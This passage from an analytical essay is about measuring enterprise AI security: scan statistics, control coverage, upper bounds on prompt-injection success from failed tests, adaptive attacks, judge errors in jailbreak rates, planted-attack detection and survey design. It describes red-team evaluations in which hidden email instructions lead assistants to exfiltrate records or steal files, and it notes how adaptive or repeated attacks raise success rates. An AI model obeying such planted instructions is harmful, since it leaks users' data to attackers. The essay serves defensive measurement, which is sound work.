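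Among organisations that used Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models and agents, 57.1% hadn't configured Bedrock's own guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. A survey respondent might not have known that. However, some of those organisations could have been using another supplier's filter or one they wrote themselves. The scan also can't show whether the other 42.9% had guardrails that would stop a malicious document.

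Scans also miss some AI use. Orca's ranking of the most widely used models contains only OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, and Orca acknowledges that its data doesn't capture the use of Claude in the same way. An office assistant that a company rents as a finished product may not appear in the company's cloud account. Scans are therefore more useful for companies that build AI applications than for those that only buy them.

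Headline numbers from scans need as much checking as those from surveys. Orca reports that 80% of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, had all five of the service's main insecure default settings. One of the five is the absence of IMDSv2, a newer protection for credentials. Orca's breakdown shows that 47.9% lacked that protection, so at most 47.9% can have had all five. The 80% would be consistent with the share that had at least one of the settings, since 78.3% had the most common one. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) repeats the 80% and lists the same five settings, but it doesn't confirm the figure because it is Orca's own summary, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's site.

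Orca also reports that 99.9% of alerts about AI software with an available fix were still open. Any scanner that deletes an alert once the customer installs the fix would show close to 100%, however quickly customers worked. A more useful measure would be how many days customers take to install a fix after it becomes available.

The best argument for scanning is that it measures settings directly, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion. Between Orca's 2024 and 2026 reports, the share of SageMaker users without IMDSv2 fell from 77% to 47.9%. New customers may account for some of that change, but a change in survey respondents' confidence over the same period would be much harder to interpret.

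### From 60% to 30%

The manufacturer has five of the eight asset classes, which gives it 30 relevant cells. Its security team finds a control in 18 of them, so coverage looks like 60%. The team then tests each control. (These numbers, like the others for this company, are invented.)

| Function | Relevant cells | Cells with a control | Controls that pass a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 5 | 4 | 2 |
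| Identify | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Protect | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detect | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Respond | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Recover | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 9 |

Only nine controls work, so coverage is 30% and the coverage gap is 70%. The tests can be simple. For governance, the team asks three managers who is allowed to switch the assistant off, and gets three different names. To test the inventory of agent accounts, it looks for accounts that are missing from the list. For recovery, it tries to restore the assistant's search index from a backup and finds that the backup is eight months old.

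The percentage is easy to manipulate by changing which cells count as relevant. If the team declared ten of the empty cells irrelevant, its untested coverage would rise from 60% to 90% without any new controls. The team should therefore write down why it excluded each cell and have someone else check the reasons.

A new edition of the grid could also change the result. Zeltser writes that he and Yu aren't certain they grouped the asset classes correctly. Suppose the manufacturer has a control in all six cells of one row, and the next edition splits that row in two. The company's untested coverage would rise to 67%, with controls in 24 of 36 cells. To compare one year with the next, it would have to recalculate the old figure with the new rows.

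Each cell also counts equally towards the percentage. If none of the nine working controls limits what the assistant can open and send, an attack like EchoLeak could still succeed. The team should report the percentage together with the failures that would matter most.

### What 60 failed attacks prove

One of the manufacturer's tests consists of 60 emails containing prompt injections, and the assistant obeys none of them. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail is:

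(1 − p)ⁿ

With a true rate (p) of 5% and n at 60, the chance of a clean result is about 4.6%, or roughly one test in 20. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as implausible, so the upper limit (the 95% bound) is about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
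| 60 | 4.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Willison describes a test in which people sent an email-reading agent 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, none of which worked. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%, but many were presumably variations on the same few ideas, so the test provides weaker evidence than 6,000 independent attempts would.

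A small success rate also matters more if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The manufacturer's clean test therefore doesn't rule out that most persistent attackers would hijack the assistant.

### When the attempts aren't independent

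Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Published tests show how wrong this assumption can be. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success rates for one attempt and for 15. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model after up to 100 attempts. The security firm Gray Swan ran the benchmarks.

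| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

In all three cases the attackers did worse than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, an assistant might always obey a malicious instruction in 5% of situations and never in the other 95%. The average success rate would be 5% per attempt, but an attacker in one of the safe situations would fail whether they tried 20 times or 2,000.

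An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. The upper limit of 5% applies only to attacks like the 60 in the test. If the manufacturer copied those 60 from a public list, the supplier may have trained the model to refuse exactly those attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the wording after each failure, as Nasr and colleagues did, rather than picking at random from the same list. The chance of success can then rise from one attempt to the next, and a test of copied attacks can't set an upper limit on it, however many of them fail.

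US government tests show how large the difference can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes the center's tests of an October 2024 Claude model. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of office tasks and tried them on other tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

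Newer models resist attacks better, but the result still depends on how much effort the attacker makes. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model let through 13% of attacks when the attacker had a budget of 150 queries, and 34% at the largest budget. The attacker's skill also matters. On the same 80 scenarios, an existing attack program succeeded in 2 and the researchers' own program succeeded in 6, using at most 25 queries. With numbers this small, chance could explain some of the difference.

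The manufacturer can get a more useful limit by counting attackers instead of emails. Suppose ten testers, working separately, each spend a day adapting their attacks to the assistant, and all ten fail. The first formula, with n at 10, gives an upper limit of 26%, meaning that up to about a quarter of similar testers might succeed in a day. This limit is higher than 5% but much closer to what the board wants to know. It doesn't cover an attacker who is more skilled or has a month.

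An adaptive attacker's repeated failures are stronger evidence that a defence works when there is also a reason for them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked the model's answers before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Persuading the model didn't get the attacker past this software, because the model didn't make the final decision. Such a filter probably works best when it can be given the exact secrets to look for.

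### Why published success rates rarely compare

A buyer comparing the safety of two assistants may find that their suppliers measured different things. In 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' published tests. Anthropic gave attack success rates after one attempt and after many, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, Meta used 97 tasks from a public benchmark, and Google had published no test of prompt injection for the models in question.

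In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in research on jailbreaks. They note that a success rate usually counts how many of the attacker's goals succeed, so it rises if each goal gets more attempts. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak worked on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. But their method produced 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while the rival produced only one. A method that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

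To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 160 harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak. At a setting that made the answers highly varied, 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another team's study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded, is often another AI model and makes mistakes. The measured rate is:

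(share of successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant obeys 2% of malicious emails, and the judge recognises 90% of those successes but counts 3% of the failures as successes too. The measured rate would be 4.7%, and most of the counted successes would be mistakes. With so few flagged cases, an employee can read each one.

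The setting can make more difference than the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The manufacturer therefore can't apply a supplier's figure for coding to an assistant that reads email.

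An average can also hide how often the most damaging attacks succeed. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. The data theft succeeded less often than the average, but one success would do far more damage than sending harmless emails. A company should report a separate rate for each kind of harm, along with the number of attempts, the setting and whether the attackers adapted.

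### How many attacks does monitoring notice?

To measure its detection rates, the manufacturer plants harmless attacks without telling its analysts. Over a month, testers send the assistant 20 emails whose hidden instructions make it open a harmless web page. They also send 20 files of invented customer records to an outside address. The analysts notice 16 of the files and two of the emails, so the detection rates are 80% for the files and 10% for the emails.

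The company can use these rates to correct its incident count. If it recorded three real prompt injections last year and notices one in ten, the true number is probably about 30. But that rate is based on only two detections out of 20 planted injections, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and the number of real injections from about 9 to 240. Even that range is too narrow, because chance also affects how many real injections the company recorded. With 20 detections out of 200 planted injections, the range for the detection rate would shrink to roughly 6% to 15%.

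The team needs to define "noticed" before the test begins. It should record separately whether the analysts found the outcome and whether they found the route, and how long each took. It should also count false alarms, because a monitor that flags every incoming email would catch all 20 injections but be useless.

Planted attacks may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Testers tend to use tricks they already know, while a careful attacker can make the assistant finish the employee's task as usual to avoid suspicion. Analysts may also look harder than usual if they suspect a test, though spreading the attacks over the whole year reduces this problem.

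### Is 10% of the budget too little?

Suppose the manufacturer spends 10% of its AI security budget on attacks on models and the rest on data exposure. To calculate the priority gap, it has to estimate the expected yearly loss from each type of incident. For now, it counts leaks caused by prompt injection as attacks on models, so that no incident is counted twice.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
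|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 10% to 20% | $4 million | $0.4 million to $0.8 million |
| Attacks on models | 1% to 15% | $3 million | $0.03 million to $0.45 million |

Attacks on models make up the smallest share of the total loss when their own loss is lowest and the loss from data exposure is highest: 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.8), or about 4%. In the opposite case, the share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.4), or about 53%. The 10% priority given to attacks on models could therefore be anywhere from 6 percentage points too high to 43 points too low, so this evidence doesn't show that it is wrong.

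Better data on attacks would help most, because the estimate for attacks is by far the less certain of the two. If the company narrowed its estimate of the yearly chance of an attack on a model to between 3% and 6%, the expected loss from attacks would be $90,000 to $180,000, and its share of the total would be 10% to 31%. The 10% budget share would then be at the bottom of the range, and the security chief would have a reasonable case for raising it.

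A known gap still wouldn't prove a mistake, because it may make sense to spend little on a large threat that has no effective control, as in Gordon and Loeb's model. The manufacturer should also list separately the cost of controls that reduce both risks, such as limits on the files its assistant can open, because assigning their full cost to either threat would distort both budget shares.

### Counting one leak twice

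The company can't avoid the overlap between the two threats just by putting each incident in one group, because the result depends on which group it chooses. Suppose it has better estimates of its expected losses and arranges them by route and outcome:

| Route | Data exposed | Other harm, such as a false payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a model | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Any other route | $400,000 | Outside both categories | $400,000 |
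| Total | $600,000 | $50,000 | $650,000 |

If one analyst adds up the expected losses from all data exposure and another adds up those from all attacks on models, they get $600,000 and $250,000. These total $850,000, but the company expects to lose only $650,000. Both analysts counted the $200,000 from leaks that begin with an attack on a model.

Counting each incident once avoids double counting, but the result still depends on how the company classifies those leaks. If it classifies them as data exposure, attacks on models account for only 8% of the loss, and a 10% budget share looks slightly generous. If it classifies them by how the data leaked, attacks on models account for 38% of the loss, and the same budget looks far too small.

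The remedy is to record the route and the outcome in separate fields, and to allow "unknown" for the route. Tests can use the same two fields. For example, CAISI's testers planted instructions telling an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The route in that test is prompt injection, and the outcome is data exposure.

### A better survey

Since the published surveys mix worry with readiness and routes with outcomes, a better one would describe specific events and ask about each of them separately. Four events would cover much of the ground:

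- An employee pastes customer records into a public chatbot.
- A malicious email makes an AI assistant send customer records to an outsider.
- A false document makes an AI assistant give staff the wrong bank details.
- Somebody copies a model that the organisation trained.

The first two events have the same outcome but happen in different ways, so the survey could show whether respondents fear leaks in general or only those caused by careless staff. Respondents would answer the same four questions about each event.

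| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is this to happen to you in the next 12 months? | Under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20%, over 20%, don't know |
| Impact | What would it probably cost you in total? | Ranges of money, don't know |
| Readiness | Have you tested a control against it in the past year? | Passed, failed, not tested, no control |
| Spending | What did you spend last year mainly on preventing it? | An amount, with shared controls listed separately |

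Respondents rate each event separately, so concern about one doesn't hide concern about the rest. Their answers on likelihood and impact also give a rough expected loss to compare with spending, though they may have little basis for those answers. A large share of "don't know" answers would be worth publishing, because a survey without that option produces a ranking even when respondents are guessing.

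The survey should also ask whether the organisation uses someone else's AI service, builds on someone else's model or trains its own. Organisations that train no models should skip the question about a model being copied, and the published results should record them as "not applicable" for that question.

Splitting the results this way requires a large sample. With 400 respondents in each group, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a single year's result and about seven for the change between two years. With 100, those margins double. Respondents should come from a random sample of companies, not from a vendor's customers or a security group's members.

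Repeating the survey every year would show whether priorities respond to events, such as a publicised attack or the AI Act duties that start to apply in December 2027. The researchers should keep the wording the same and return to the same organisations where they can, so that changes in the answers don't just reflect who replied. They can add questions about new threats without altering the old ones.

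Finally, the researchers could check a random subset of the answers. With permission, they would scan the settings of perhaps 100 organisations and send each one's AI assistant the same set of harmless imitations of malicious emails, which testers would adapt. If 60 of those organisations reported a control that had passed a test and only 30 of the controls worked, readers could estimate how far to discount the other answers on readiness. Organisations that expect to fail would be more likely to refuse the check, so the true share of working controls would probably be even lower.
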